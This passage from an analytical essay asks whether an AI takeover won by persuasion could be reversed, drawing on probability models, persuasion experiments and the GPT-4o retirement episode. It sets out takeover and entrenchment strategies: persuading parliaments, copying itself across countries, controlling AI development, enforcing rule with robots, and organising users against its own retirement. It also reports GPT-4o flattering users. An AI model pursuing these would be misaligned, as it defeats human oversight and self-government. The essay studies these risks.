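Suppose the lock-in rate μ is 0.05 for the first five years and 0.30 after that, with λ still at 0.10. In the first five years, people undo the takeover in about 35% of cases and lose their chance in about 18%. They recover in only a quarter of the remaining 47%, which adds 12 percentage points and brings r, the overall chance of recovery, to about 47%. With c at zero, the expected loss from persuasion is 2.65%, which ranks it above the kinetic route. The initial lock-in rate would have ranked it below, but lock-in would have to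 stay that slow for almost fifteen years for the lower rank to hold.

Correction may also start late, because people who have been persuaded don't at first see anything to correct. If λ is zero for the first five years while μ is 0.05 throughout, r falls from 67% to 52%. A delay of about eighteen months is enough to bring r below the break-even point of 62%. An estimate of λ therefore has to account for how long people take to want the AI removed, as well as how quickly they could then remove it.

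Changes can also make recovery more likely. If the AI governed badly and its failures became obvious after five years, λ might triple to 0.30. With μ at 0.05, r would then be 76% and the expected loss only 1.2%.

The two rates may also affect each other. A failed attempt to remove the AI could raise μ by showing the AI whom to dismiss or arrest, or raise λ by teaching people what to do differently next time. The simple model omits both effects, as well as the possibility of a second takeover after the first recovery. If people removed one AI and kept building others like it, they might have to win the race several times, so r should include only recoveries that last.

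### What published ratings imply

Few published ratings separate the chance of a scenario from the chance that it would be permanent. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the Delphi study, asked experts to spread 100 points over five levels of severity for each risk. Assuming no additional measures against AI risks, they gave weapons and cyberattacks a 21.0% chance of causing catastrophic harm, the highest level, within five years, and false information a 12.8% chance.

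This is weak support for ranking persuasion lower, because "false information" in the study means falsehoods that AI systems generate or spread inadvertently, which is a poor stand-in for deliberate persuasion. The catastrophic level also starts at a million deaths or $100 billion in financial losses. Humanity could recover from either, so a good deal of the 21.0% would count for less under the first premise.

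The severity scale partly accounts for permanence. In the definitions published by MIT FutureTech, "authoritarian takeover" is level 4 and "authoritarian lock-in" is level 5. But on a five-level scale, one step makes little difference to an average. Suppose a takeover scores 4 if people recover from it and 5 if they don't. With a 95% chance of recovery, its average score is 4.05. With a 5% chance, it is 4.95, which is only 22% higher. By the expected-loss formula, with c at 10%, the second takeover is between six and seven times as bad as the first. The Delphi study also warns that its levels may not match across types of harm, and that authoritarian lock-in might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

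Martin's intuitive scores for human misuse of AI, which the Center on Long-Term Risk published in November 2024, are closer to the formula because they rate the two factors separately. They are evidence about how the factors combine rather than about misaligned AI. Each score is out of 10, and the last column below multiplies the two, which Martin does not do.

| Scenario | Main means | Likelihood | Chance of being existential | Product |
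|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21st Century Visigoths | Terrorism with bioweapons, drones and cyberattacks | 5 | 8 | 40 |
| The 60 Second War | War between the US and China with bioweapons and advanced nuclear weapons | 4 | 9 | 36 |
| Cascading Collapse | Cyberattack on a highly automated economy | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Hell on Earth | Persuasion that spreads ideologies glorifying suffering | 2 | 8 | 16 |
| Silent Strings | Propaganda and economic dependence that spread a totalitarian ideology | 3 | 5 | 15 |
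| 2084 | Military conquest by a totalitarian state | 2 | 6 | 12 |
| Heaven on Earth | Addictive virtual worlds that change what people value | 3 | 4 | 12 |

Silent Strings and 2084 come closest to a controlled comparison because both end in global totalitarian rule, Silent Strings mainly through persuasion and 2084 through conquest. Martin gives Silent Strings a slightly lower chance of being existential (5 versus 6). Its product is still higher because Martin thinks it is more likely, since it doesn't require a state with both a rare ambition to conquer the world and a huge technological lead.

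Martin's stated reason for the one-point difference in severity is that there is more uncertainty about how bad the ideology would be "if it spread consensually", since people are less likely to accept truly abhorrent values without force. So this difference isn't mainly a discount for recoverability either. It concerns the value of life under the regime, which the simple formula sets at zero. If a permanent regime preserved some of the future's value, the expected loss would shrink in proportion. In the invented example with fast lock-in and c at zero, the AI would have to preserve about half of that value before persuasion ranked below the kinetic route.

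Two of the other ratings already account for the chance that the outcome won't last. Heaven on Earth scores only 4 partly because nothing enforces the undesirable state it leads to. Hell on Earth could lead to suffering worse than extinction, but Martin limits its score to 8 because it too might not last. Discounting these scores further because beliefs can change would therefore count the same consideration twice.

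Hell on Earth has the same severity score as 21st Century Visigoths, the scenario with the highest product, so the gap between their products (16 against 40) comes entirely from likelihood. Martin doubted in 2024 that AI could convert whole populations without the help of a coercive state. That doubt lowers the rank of Hell on Earth, the worst persuasion scenario, more than any expectation that people would recover from it.

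## What people would have to do to undo persuasion-won power

The argument's second premise is that power won by persuasion rests on beliefs, and beliefs can change back. In the race between correction and lock-in, this amounts to saying that the correction rate λ is high. But an AI doesn't lose control of budgets, policing and defence because some voters have second thoughts. To undo the takeover, people would have to:

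1. notice that something has influenced them
2. trace the influence to the AI
3. want to reverse its results
4. coordinate with others who want the same
5. act against the AI and its human allies
6. restore institutions that work without it

In the example of the assistant and the parliaments, people still have the skills, equipment and legal powers to do all this. But the AI has damaged their judgement of it, their trust in one another, and their willingness to use those powers.

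### Noticing the influence and tracing it

A persuasive AI has to change minds through what it tells people, so anyone who asks it the same questions every month can check whether its answers have shifted. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, suggest that such independent audits could catch a chatbot that has begun to push a political line. People able to run these audits would remain after the takeover, but they might have no one to commission them. Few people audit an adviser they trust, and the assistant in the example has spent years leading officials to doubt the colleagues who want an audit.

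Users themselves see only faint signs that a chatbot is trying to persuade them. Velez and colleagues built a chatbot and gave it to 3,160 registered voters from three US states, who first used it as an ordinary assistant for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. Afterwards, this group rated the chatbot only about an eighth of a point higher on five-point scales of bias and intent to persuade than users of the unmodified version did. The two groups trusted it about equally. Detecting a difference that small takes two large groups, and a country where everybody used the same assistant would have no unaffected group for comparison.

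False claims don't seem to put people on their guard either. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had people debate policy with AI models and with human persuaders, then checked the persuaders' claims. The share of inaccurate claims barely correlated (0.05) with people's sense that their partner had "lied or made things up". Clumsier attempts are easier to spot, as when the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments in May 2025.

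Tracing the influence is harder when it passes through other people. A voter in the example may have heard the case against audits only from a candidate whose speech the assistant wrote and from her lonely brother, who talks to it every evening. An audit of what the assistant told her would then find nothing. Auditors also need something to compare the assistant's answers with, such as an earlier version, but if the model has tilted its advice ever since its release, no earlier version gives unbiased advice.

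False alarms add to the difficulty. The losing side in any close election will have a motive to blame AI, so by the time somebody makes a true accusation, the public may have heard and dismissed a dozen others.

### Wanting to reverse it

People would also have to want to undo the takeover, and someone who accepts that the assistant changed their mind may be glad that it did. Persuasion damages this step most directly, because the people who have to correct the takeover are the ones the AI has won over. If an AI wrecks a power grid, everyone wants the grid back, but people it has persuaded that it should govern may see nothing to put right, even though they still have their intelligence and their memories of life before.

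People could regain the will to act on their own if an AI's effect on their beliefs fades with time. Several experiments have measured how fast the effect fades by questioning people again weeks or months after they talked with a persuasive AI.

The best-known early result suggested that the effects of AI persuasion last. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), 2,190 Americans each described a conspiracy theory they believed, then discussed it for three rounds with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against it. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect had not shrunk two months later.

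Studies of political opinion have found much more fading. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 UK adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models for nine minutes on average. In the experiment with a follow-up, GPT-4o moved opinion by about 10 points on a 100-point scale, and 36% to 42% of the effect remained after a month.

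*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested AI models that argued for a candidate in the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. About 2,300 Americans, 1,500 Canadians and 2,100 Poles took part. The models moved voters who favoured the other side by up to about 4 points in the US and by about 10 in Canada and Poland. Roughly a third of the effect remained more than a month later. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), so a hidden campaign might work differently.

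The longest follow-up comes from the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, who contacted their participants again that September. For the 2,782 people who answered, a median of ten months had passed since they took part. The AI models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

| Experiment | AI's effect straight afterwards | Time to follow-up | Share remaining |
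|---|---|---|---|
| Costello and colleagues, conspiracy theories | Belief down about 20% | 2 months | All of it |
| Velez and colleagues, side experiment on social media | 0.17 standard deviations | 3 weeks | 60% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), UK political issues | About 10 points | 1 month | 36–42% |
| Lin and colleagues, national elections | Up to 4 points (US), about 10 (Canada and Poland) | Over 1 month | About a third |
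| Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), UK political issues | 12.9 points | 5–10 months | About 15% |

The conspiracy study may be the exception because its AI was arguing against false beliefs. A person who gives up a conspiracy theory may meet little that revives it, whereas a person who changes their mind about a live political issue goes back to the same friends and news. If that is the reason, the fading depends on surroundings the AI hasn't changed, and in the persuasion-led scenario the person's friends have been talking to the assistant too.

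Google DeepMind's manipulation study can't show how long persuasion lasts, because it measured people's views and choices straight after the conversation. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine studies with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Gemini 3 Pro tried to steer them towards a policy, an investment or a food supplement without revealing its goal, while a comparison group read cards slanted the same way. The model's advantage over the cards was clearest for investments and least clear for supplements. DeepMind's summary, *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), cautions that behaviour in a controlled setting doesn't necessarily predict behaviour outside it.

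When the researchers in the study told the model to use manipulative tactics such as appeals to fear or guilt, these appeared in 30.3% of its replies, compared with 8.8% when they gave it only the hidden goal. Yet the two versions were often about equally effective, so a watchdog that counted manipulative phrases could miss an AI that was winning people over without them.

### From one conversation to a lasting campaign

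A one-off conversation shows how far an AI can move someone and how quickly the effect fades once the AI stops, but not what happens if the AI continues. Suppose a monthly conversation moves a person by 10 points each time, and 40% of the accumulated shift survives until the next one. The shift settles into a cycle, falling from 16.7 points just after each conversation to 6.7 just before the next, and never disappears. This assumes that later conversations work as well as the first. If people get bored or suspicious, the shift will be smaller.

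The experiment by Velez and colleagues comes closest to testing a lasting campaign, and the campaign had little effect. Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations. A single openly persuasive conversation at the end moved it by 0.36 in a group that had used the unmodified chatbot. If the question had been on a ballot, the campaign would have shifted about 1% of the vote and the single conversation 21%. Weekly surveys showed no clear sign that the campaign's effect grew over time.

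Part of the explanation is that the chatbot rarely had a chance to bring up basic income. It did so in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about the economy. But people whose conversations offered more chances weren't more persuaded. A passing remark in a conversation about something else seems to be much less persuasive than a sustained argument.

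These results count against the easiest version of the persuasion-led scenario, in which an AI slips a political message into everyday help and a population gradually comes to agree. They are weaker evidence about the assistant in the example, which has years to work with and isn't limited to one policy. Velez and colleagues changed only the chatbot's instructions, and they note that training a model specifically to persuade could make it more effective. They also gave people only four weeks to get used to the chatbot. *Talk2AI* (2026), a dataset of conversations in which people discussed the same topic with an AI model over four weeks, may help researchers study repeated persuasion, but it also covers a much shorter period than the scenario.

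An AI might not need lasting persuasion to gain power, since a parliament only has to be in favour on the day it votes. If the enthusiasm then faded as it did in the ten-month follow-up, many people would want the law repealed within a year, as the second premise requires. But some of the voters' support comes from the assistant's good work, and every useful answer renews it. In the experiments, the persuader also stopped talking to people after the conversation. After a takeover, people would first have to silence the AI, which is a large part of the correction they are supposed to become willing to make as their support fades.

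### Coordinating with others who agree

Suppose that 40% of citizens now want the assistant gone. They still have phones, parties, trade unions and the right to assemble, and 40% of a country is far more people than most successful protest movements have had. But if the assistant has convinced each of them that almost everyone else loves it, as in an undesired dystopia, speaking up will seem pointless and risky. It could easily give that impression if people ask it what the public thinks.

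An honest opinion poll or a secret ballot could reveal the 40%, and one large demonstration might too. Support for the AI that rests on people's mistaken beliefs about each other is therefore more fragile than it looks, and it can collapse in days once people discover the mistake.

The dissenters would also have to win over some of the undecided while the AI argued against them. In the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 56 elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, and paid them to research their topics. The AI models were still more persuasive by 4.6 points. Forty-three of the debaters then practised against the AI that had beaten them and studied what it would have written in their place, but they were still 4.1 points behind. They matched the AI only when the researchers limited it to human typing speed and human-length messages. Without those limits,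 the AI wrote 294 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54, and made about three times as many checkable claims per conversation as it did under the limits.

All of these conversations took place in writing and between strangers. A family member talking in person may be more persuasive than a champion debater in a chat window, but the experiments didn't test this. A movement could also use AI models, if it had access to ones that the takeover hadn't compromised.

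### Acting against the AI: the case of GPT-4o

No one has yet had to remove an AI that held political power. The closest precedent is OpenAI's attempt to change and then withdraw GPT-4o, which was the default model in ChatGPT for 451 days starting in May 2024.

The first episode lasted less than a week. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on April 24 and 25, 2025, that made it flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. By Sunday, April 27, the company could see something was wrong, and it changed the model's instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed the behaviour on giving too much weight to short-term feedback from users.

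OpenAI's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes how the update got through testing. Some of the company's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. But a small number of ordinary users had tried it and seemed to like it, and OpenAI sided with them, a decision it later called "the wrong call". In effect, the people the model was flattering were judging whether it was fit for release, which is a small-scale version of the problem at the "want" step. OpenAI was able to correct the mistake because it had other evidence and didn't need the users' agreement to act.

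On August 7, 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT. In *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, Willison (2025) describes the withdrawal as a big surprise that made a lot of people very unhappy. On August 8, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced in a post that Willison reproduces that Plus subscribers could keep using GPT-4o while the company watched how many did. Within about a week, GPT-4o was a standard option for all paying users, and Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users*.

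In *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, published on January 29, 2026, OpenAI (2026) said it had reversed its first attempt to retire GPT-4o because some paying users needed more time to move their work to another model and preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth. OpenAI had since tried to give its newer models more of those qualities, and only 0.1% of users were still choosing GPT-4o each day. It left ChatGPT on February 13, six months after the first attempt. OpenAI said business and education customers could use it inside their own customised chatbots until April 3. Outside developers can still build on two versions of it until January 14, 2027, OpenAI's listed shutdown date.

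The users who wanted to keep the model were well organised. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o, written in 38 languages from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping the model, 37% appealed to trust, emotional support or an ongoing relationship with it. Only 2.3% of all the posts that Wu could interpret were mainly about finding an alternative. Because Wu searched for the campaign's hashtag, we can't estimate from this sample how many users felt this way. It does show that thousands of strangers could coordinate within days over an AI model, although they did so to defend it.

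Another study of the campaign, *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), traces the resistance to people's reliance on the model in their work and their attachment to it as a companion. It also concludes that taking away users' choice helped turn complaints into protest, which may be why a gradual retirement went better than a sudden one. Posting peaked around the February retirement, at a higher level than in August, but OpenAI went ahead. By then it had given most users time to move and had built them a replacement.

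The protest delayed the retirement by six months but didn't prevent it, which could be evidence that persuasion-won power is recoverable. There could also be evidence against this in August, when users' attachment was enough to make a company reverse its decision within a day or so. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's warning that a model built for emotional attunement can lead its users to oppose its retirement.

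Either way, it is weak evidence about takeover, because OpenAI always owned the model and could switch it off at any time, while the users could only complain or cancel their subscriptions. In the example, the assistant's supporters include the ministers who would have to sign the order and the soldiers who would have to enforce it. The next section covers the different difficulty that arises if the AI itself enforces the law by then.

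GPT-4o was also not known to be organising its defenders, who acted for their own reasons. A model that was trying to stay in service could have told them whom to write to, drafted their letters and warned them months ahead. The episode therefore gives a rough idea of how much resistance attachment can produce without any strategy behind it, and a misaligned AI could build on that resistance by organising it.

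### Restoring institutions

If the repeal passes and the operators switch the assistant off, people have to run the budget themselves. The ministries, statute books and tax records still exist, which is a great advantage over rebuilding after a war. But if the assistant has drafted the finance ministry's budgets for eight years, the officials who used to do it may have retired, and the assistant will have written many of the records people need to take over.

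Officials' loyalties would also be a problem. West Germany staffed its courts after 1945 with many judges who had served under the Nazis, partly because few other people had the training. A government that had just removed the assistant would face a similar choice between dismissing the officials who had supported it and relying on them. In West Germany, occupying powers had removed the old regime by force and supervised its replacement, but after a worldwide takeover there would be no outside power left to do that.

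The fading of AI persuasion helps most at this stage, because the assistant has actually stopped trying to persuade people. If the ten-month follow-up is any guide, most of the opinion shift caused by the assistant's arguments would be gone within a year. Distrust between the people who removed the assistant and those who liked it could last longer, since it wouldn't depend on continued persuasion by the assistant.

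There is some evidence that people's judgement can improve with help. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026), a study with 400 participants, found that a reflective conversation with an AI made people more ready to accept that they might be wrong, and that the effect was just as large two weeks later. Like the study of conspiracy theories, it suggests that AI could help to undo the damage, but people who had just removed one persuasive AI would need a good reason to trust the next.

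### Multiplying the steps

A full correction needs all six steps, so its probability is the product of theirs. With a 70% chance at each step, it is 0.7 multiplied by itself six times:

0.7⁶ ≈ 12%

If each step has an 80% chance of success, the chance that every step succeeds is 26%. At 90% per step, it is 53%. In the earlier comparison of two invented routes, persuasion ranked below the kinetic route only if the chance of recovery was above 62%. A single attempt would reach that level only if each step had about a 92% chance of success.

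A calculation like this can make any event look unlikely if it splits the event into enough steps and gives each a modest probability. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. Avoiding it requires estimating each step's probability on the assumption that the earlier steps succeeded. If most of a country has already noticed the manipulation, traced it to the AI and decided to end it, the chance that people then manage to coordinate is probably well above 70%.

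The steps also depend on each other because the AI's skill at persuasion affects all of them. Suppose the AI is equally likely to be a mediocre persuader, which gives people a 95% chance of succeeding at each step, or a brilliant one, which gives them 45%. The average for each step is still 70%. But people correct the takeover 74% of the time in the mediocre case and less than 1% of the time in the brilliant one. That averages to 37%, about three times the figure for independent steps. The higher number isn't very reassuring, because nearly all of it comes from the mediocre case.

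Dependence between noticing and acting can also lower the odds of doing both. A heavy-handed AI is easy to notice and hard to act against, while a subtle one that relies on goodwill may be easy to remove once noticed. Suppose people have a 95% chance of noticing the heavy-handed AI and a 45% chance of then acting successfully against it, while for the subtle AI the chances are 45% and 95%. They then have a 43% chance of getting through both steps with either AI. Averaged across the two AIs, the chance of each step is 70%, so treating the steps as independent would give 49%.

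People might get more than one attempt. If each had an independent 12% chance, five attempts would succeed at least once 47% of the time. If the AI could be either mediocre or brilliant, the first attempt has a 37% chance, but if it fails, the second has only a 16% chance, because the failure makes it more likely that the AI is brilliant.

The correction rate λ is the chance of completing the chain in one attempt multiplied by the number of attempts per year. With a 12% chance each time, people would have to try about every fourteen months to reach the rate of 0.10 per year in the earlier example. If they could try only at elections held every four years, λ would be about 0.03. The overall chance of recovery would then be 37% instead of 67%, even with slow lock-in at 0.05 per year.

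## How a reversible takeover could become permanent

If people try to remove an AI and fail, they can try again only if the failure leaves them able to. The AI can use its current support to stop depending on support later. How quickly it does this determines the lock-in rate in the race between correction and lock-in.

### What lock-in means

In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman say a feature of the world becomes locked in at some moment if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before then and is much less uncertain afterwards. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do more or less any intellectual work a person can.) The paper's main concern is global value lock-in, after which everyone with power holds values from a much narrower range than before and is very unlikely to adopt values outside that range.

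In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill calls this the best definition of lock-in he knows, but he prefers the term in his title. "Lock-in" suggests a state that society cannot leave, whereas in many of the cases that worry him the people in power could change course but never do. He adds in *Better Futures* (2025), the collection that includes the essay, that the word also confused readers of his drafts. Defining lock-in as any state that is likely to persist doesn't work well. A loose version would include thousands of years of ordinary contentment, and a strict one would exclude a society stuck in an endless cycle of boom and bust. An effect shows persistent path-dependence if it could easily not have happened, if it lasts for a meaningful share of civilisation's lifetime, and if it changes how good we should expect even the distant future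 to be.

The important cases for persuasion are those in which people could change course but never do. The voters in the example might keep the legal right to dismiss the assistant for the next million years and never use it.

MacAskill also points out that no sharp line separates lock-in from weaker kinds of path-dependence. The race model simplifies by treating lock-in as a single event. For example, a law is locked in slightly if repealing it takes a two-thirds majority, and much more if a robot army prevents its repeal.

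### An AI-enforced constitution

Drawing on the 2022 paper, MacAskill describes how a dominant power could make a constitution last indefinitely:

1. Train an AGI to understand the constitution and to have enforcing it as its goal.
2. Give the AGI the means to enforce it. The AGI might run the country itself, or every military and police robot might obey the constitution, stop anyone from building disloyal robots, and refer disputes to the AGI.
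3. Store copies of the AGI in many places, so that no single accident or attack can destroy it.
4. As the working copies learn and change, reload the original to check that they still have the same goal.

MacAskill compares the last step to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask what they meant by the US Constitution, instead of leaving its interpretation to the Supreme Court. The constitution in such a system could contain any rules, including "the assistant governs". A single country could set up the system at home, and it would last indefinitely if that country came to dominate the world or could always keep its share of power.

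MacAskill has human rulers in mind. The first step would be easier for a misaligned AI in one way, because it could copy itself instead of writing its goals down. But it would be in power because its developers had failed to give it the goals they intended, and it might have the same trouble giving its own goals to a more capable successor. If so, it would have to choose between staying at its current level of capability and risking a successor with different goals.

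The voters in the example could agree to most of these steps without feeling they had given anything up. Backup copies are the easiest step to win support for, because a government that relied on one AI would look reckless without them. OpenAI could retire GPT-4o because the company controlled the computers it ran on. Once forty countries hold copies of the assistant, people who want to retire it have to persuade each country separately.

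Checking successors against the original would make the assistant itself the standard, but it sounds like a safety audit, and people who worry about AI systems drifting from their instructions might demand it. Even an unchangeable constitution has respectable precedents, such as Germany's Basic Law, which does not allow any amendment to affect human dignity, democracy or the federal structure.

Enforcement is the hardest step to get consent for, because voters would have to accept police robots that will uphold the constitution even against a later majority. A persuasive ruler would presumably emphasize instead that the robots never take bribes, which might make them popular. A ban on unapproved military AI might be easier to accept because it sounds like arms control.

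Voters' consent to enforcement has to last only until the robots are working. If the robots take six months to deliver, voters' enthusiasm may fade as it did in the experiments, but only after the robots are already working.

One defence is to make every such law lapse unless people renew it, so that an AI would have to win the same vote repeatedly. MacAskill suggests this for major new laws and institutions, and cites Thomas Jefferson's view that every law naturally expires after 19 years. The defence helps only as long as somebody other than the AI enforces the expiry date.

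### Locking in values

Persuading existing people takes a lot of work, and much of the effect fades. A ruler who can design its subjects avoids both problems. MacAskill expects most future beings to be AIs whose makers choose their preferences, and he thinks parents may eventually be able to choose their children's preferences too. He thinks that after AGI, a dictatorship's inhabitants would more likely support the regime than secretly hate it, because they would have been made that way. In his view, a ruler who knew this would not need surveillance.

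Whatever its moral worth, such support removes the third step of the correction, in which people come to want their power back. It would also be hard to recognise from outside, because a visitor might find a free press, no secret police and regular elections that the AI always won.

Creating a human electorate by design would take a generation, because children take about eighteen years to reach voting age, but AI voters could be added much faster. In *Liberalism Forever*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) defend markets and democracy as the best institutions for the far future, but they warn that easily reproduced AI voters could break the system unless people redesign it. If the assistant persuaded the parliaments to give AIs the vote, its copies could outnumber human voters as soon as there were enough computers to run them, and it would no longer need to persuade humans.

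People might also make their own values permanent. MacAskill expects that they will one day be able to edit their beliefs and preferences precisely, and that digital people (minds that run as software) will be able to do so first. A religious zealot might choose to believe with a certainty that no evidence could shake, and social pressure might push everyone else to prove their loyalty in the same way. Some changes would leave a person with no motive to reverse them, such as choosing to obey a teacher and to go on wanting to obey.

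This would suit a ruler that is good at persuasion, because the effect of a conversation would need to last only until the appointment.

Death has so far limited how long any ruler's values could last. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. An AI ruler could copy itself in this way from the start. It could not yet design or edit human beings, though, and that part of value lock-in is probably decades away unless AI greatly speeds up neuroscience.

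### Locking in institutions

An AI can keep power over people who have turned against it if it no longer needs them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that states have served their citizens partly because they depend on them for taxes, soldiers and officials. Even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its security forces, and those people can refuse an order. States that rely on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them.

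AI could end this dependence. Kulveit and colleagues describe a state that taxes AI profits instead of wages, polices with machines, and predicts unrest well enough to stop a protest before it has any effect. Its laws might become so complicated that citizens could not use them without an AI's help.

The argument's second premise is that power won by persuasion depends on beliefs. That is true on the day the parliaments vote, when human soldiers and officials still carry out the assistant's decisions. If the assistant then replaces the soldiers with robots, its power depends on the robots, and changing people's minds no longer undoes the takeover, even though it was won by persuasion.

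Control over AI development would help the assistant keep its other powers. People trying to remove it would need other AI systems to audit it, argue against it and do its work once it is gone. If the assistant decides who may train large models, it can deny them those systems, perhaps on the plausible ground that unlicensed AI is dangerous. It can also direct research towards the robots and surveillance it still lacks.

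Some of the systems that could make a takeover permanent already exist. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) compares AI systems that enable authoritarian control under different political regimes. Their recurring features include centralised data, the merging of administrative with military infrastructure, and gaps in oversight. These features don't correspond neatly to the type of regime, and the systems don't have to be accurate or advanced to enable control. An AI that won power in a democracy might therefore inherit some of the means to keep that power.

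### Lock-in escape velocity

A ruler can make temporary power permanent in stages. MacAskill imagines a world government whose leaders can very probably stay in power for ten years. They use those years to make their rule nearly secure for the next twenty, then use those twenty to secure the next forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity", by analogy with the idea that people will live indefinitely once medicine raises their life expectancy faster than they age.

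"Very probably" depends on an unstated condition. Suppose the ruler has a 10% chance of losing power in each of these lengthening periods. The chance of surviving *n* periods is then 0.9ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero, so the ruler eventually falls. But that could take a very long time, since ten periods add up to 10,230 years and the ruler has a 35% chance of surviving them all.

To have any chance of ruling forever, the ruler also has to keep reducing the risk of losing power in each period. If that risk halves each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the chance of never falling is about 81%. MacAskill notes in a footnote that, in general, the risk of losing power at time *t* has to fall faster than 1/*t*. The difference between ten thousand years and forever makes little practical difference to people living under the regime.

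MacAskill concludes that the point of no return may come well before the technology that makes a regime permanent. In the example, the assistant might have no robot soldiers for another eight years, but if its popularity will reliably keep it in power until then, the correction window has in effect already closed, and anyone watching for the robots would notice too late. A ruler that won by persuasion is also most popular at the start, so it is best equipped to survive the early period, when its rule is most fragile.

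### Lock-in that nobody plans

Kulveit and colleagues think that humanity could permanently lose control without any AI seeking power. People steer the economy as workers and as customers. In the US, labour receives about 60% of GDP, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. If AI does the work more cheaply, competition pushes out firms that keep human staff, and people lose the wages that gave them influence as customers. People could also lose influence over culture if AI systems produce most of what they read and watch and supply much of their company.

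Fixing one of these systems can weaken another. A state might tax AI profits and pay everyone an income. This would keep people out of poverty but leave them dependent on a government that no longer needed them. Kulveit and colleagues expect such pressures to reinforce one another until the loss of influence is effectively irreversible.

After a persuasion-led takeover, the chance of recovery could fall even if the ruling AI did nothing to entrench itself. Each year of ordinary automation would reduce the economy's need for workers, so people would have less power to force change by striking. Removing the AI wouldn't restore that power.

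In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that such scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse. People interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back, and Jedlička thinks a society would be unlikely to slide into catastrophe without serious conflict. This is a good reason to doubt that disempowerment would be smooth or certain, but it is less reassuring if people like the AI. Jedlička's list of neglected social mechanisms includes attachment as well as resistance to pressure, and the users who organised around GPT-4o wanted to keep it.

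Beliefs might also become locked in by accident. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) studies a loop in which AI models learn from what people believe and then repeat it back. In the paper's mathematical model, a group of people and one AI estimate an unknown quantity. Each person keeps receiving new evidence, tells the AI what they think, and sees the AI's summary of everyone's views. People treat the summary as independent evidence, although it includes their own opinions, so they count those opinions twice and become too confident. The AI then learns from their inflated confidence, and the next round inflates it further.

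With *n* people, the group settles on a false belief if

*n* × *a* × *b* > 1

where *a* is the weight the AI gives to each person's view and *b* is the weight each person gives to the AI's, with 1 meaning as much weight as their own. For a hundred people, weights just above 0.1 are enough. Below the threshold, the group finds the truth. Above it, confidence in the shared belief grows exponentially while new evidence accumulates only at a steady rate, so the evidence never catches up. Qiu and colleagues note that the condition isn't automatically met in very large groups, because people may trust a summary of millions of views less than a talk with five friends.

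They also ran simulations in which 100 copies of a small language model played people consulting an authority, which was another copy of the same model. On each of four topics from an online debating forum, the group ended up near one extreme. Language models may defer to an authority more readily than people do, so the simulations show how the loop could work but not how likely it is.

The data from real users are mixed. Qiu and colleagues analysed WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with OpenAI's models over about a year, and measured the variety of moral, political and religious concepts in the users' messages. Variety fell over time among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5 Turbo. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three dates when a newer version of a model replaced an older one. A further analysis of the most active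 users found negative effects on all six measures of variety, but only two were statistically significant. Qiu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and say they don't yet know why the drops occur. A loss of variety also falls far short of lock-in.

The model's lock-in lasts only while the AI keeps talking. Each simulated person keeps a sound private estimate based only on their own evidence, and would return to it at the next step if the AI fell silent. Real people don't store their own evidence separately, so they would recover more slowly, but the conclusion matches the experiments in which the effects of persuasion faded after the AI stopped talking. Beliefs that depend on an AI last about as long as the AI has access to people, so control of institutions is the more serious danger in the near term.

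### Doubts about permanence

The economist Robin Hanson made the best-known objection in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, his 2022 Overcoming Bias review of MacAskill's earlier book. Hanson denies that immortality makes an agent's values stable. Firms, cities and nations can last indefinitely, but their values often change greatly. Software can also last indefinitely, but it decays, and people keep changing what it does. Hanson also doubts that any one power will take over the world, because he thinks this would require "foom", a sudden leap in which one AI becomes far more capable than everyone else combined.

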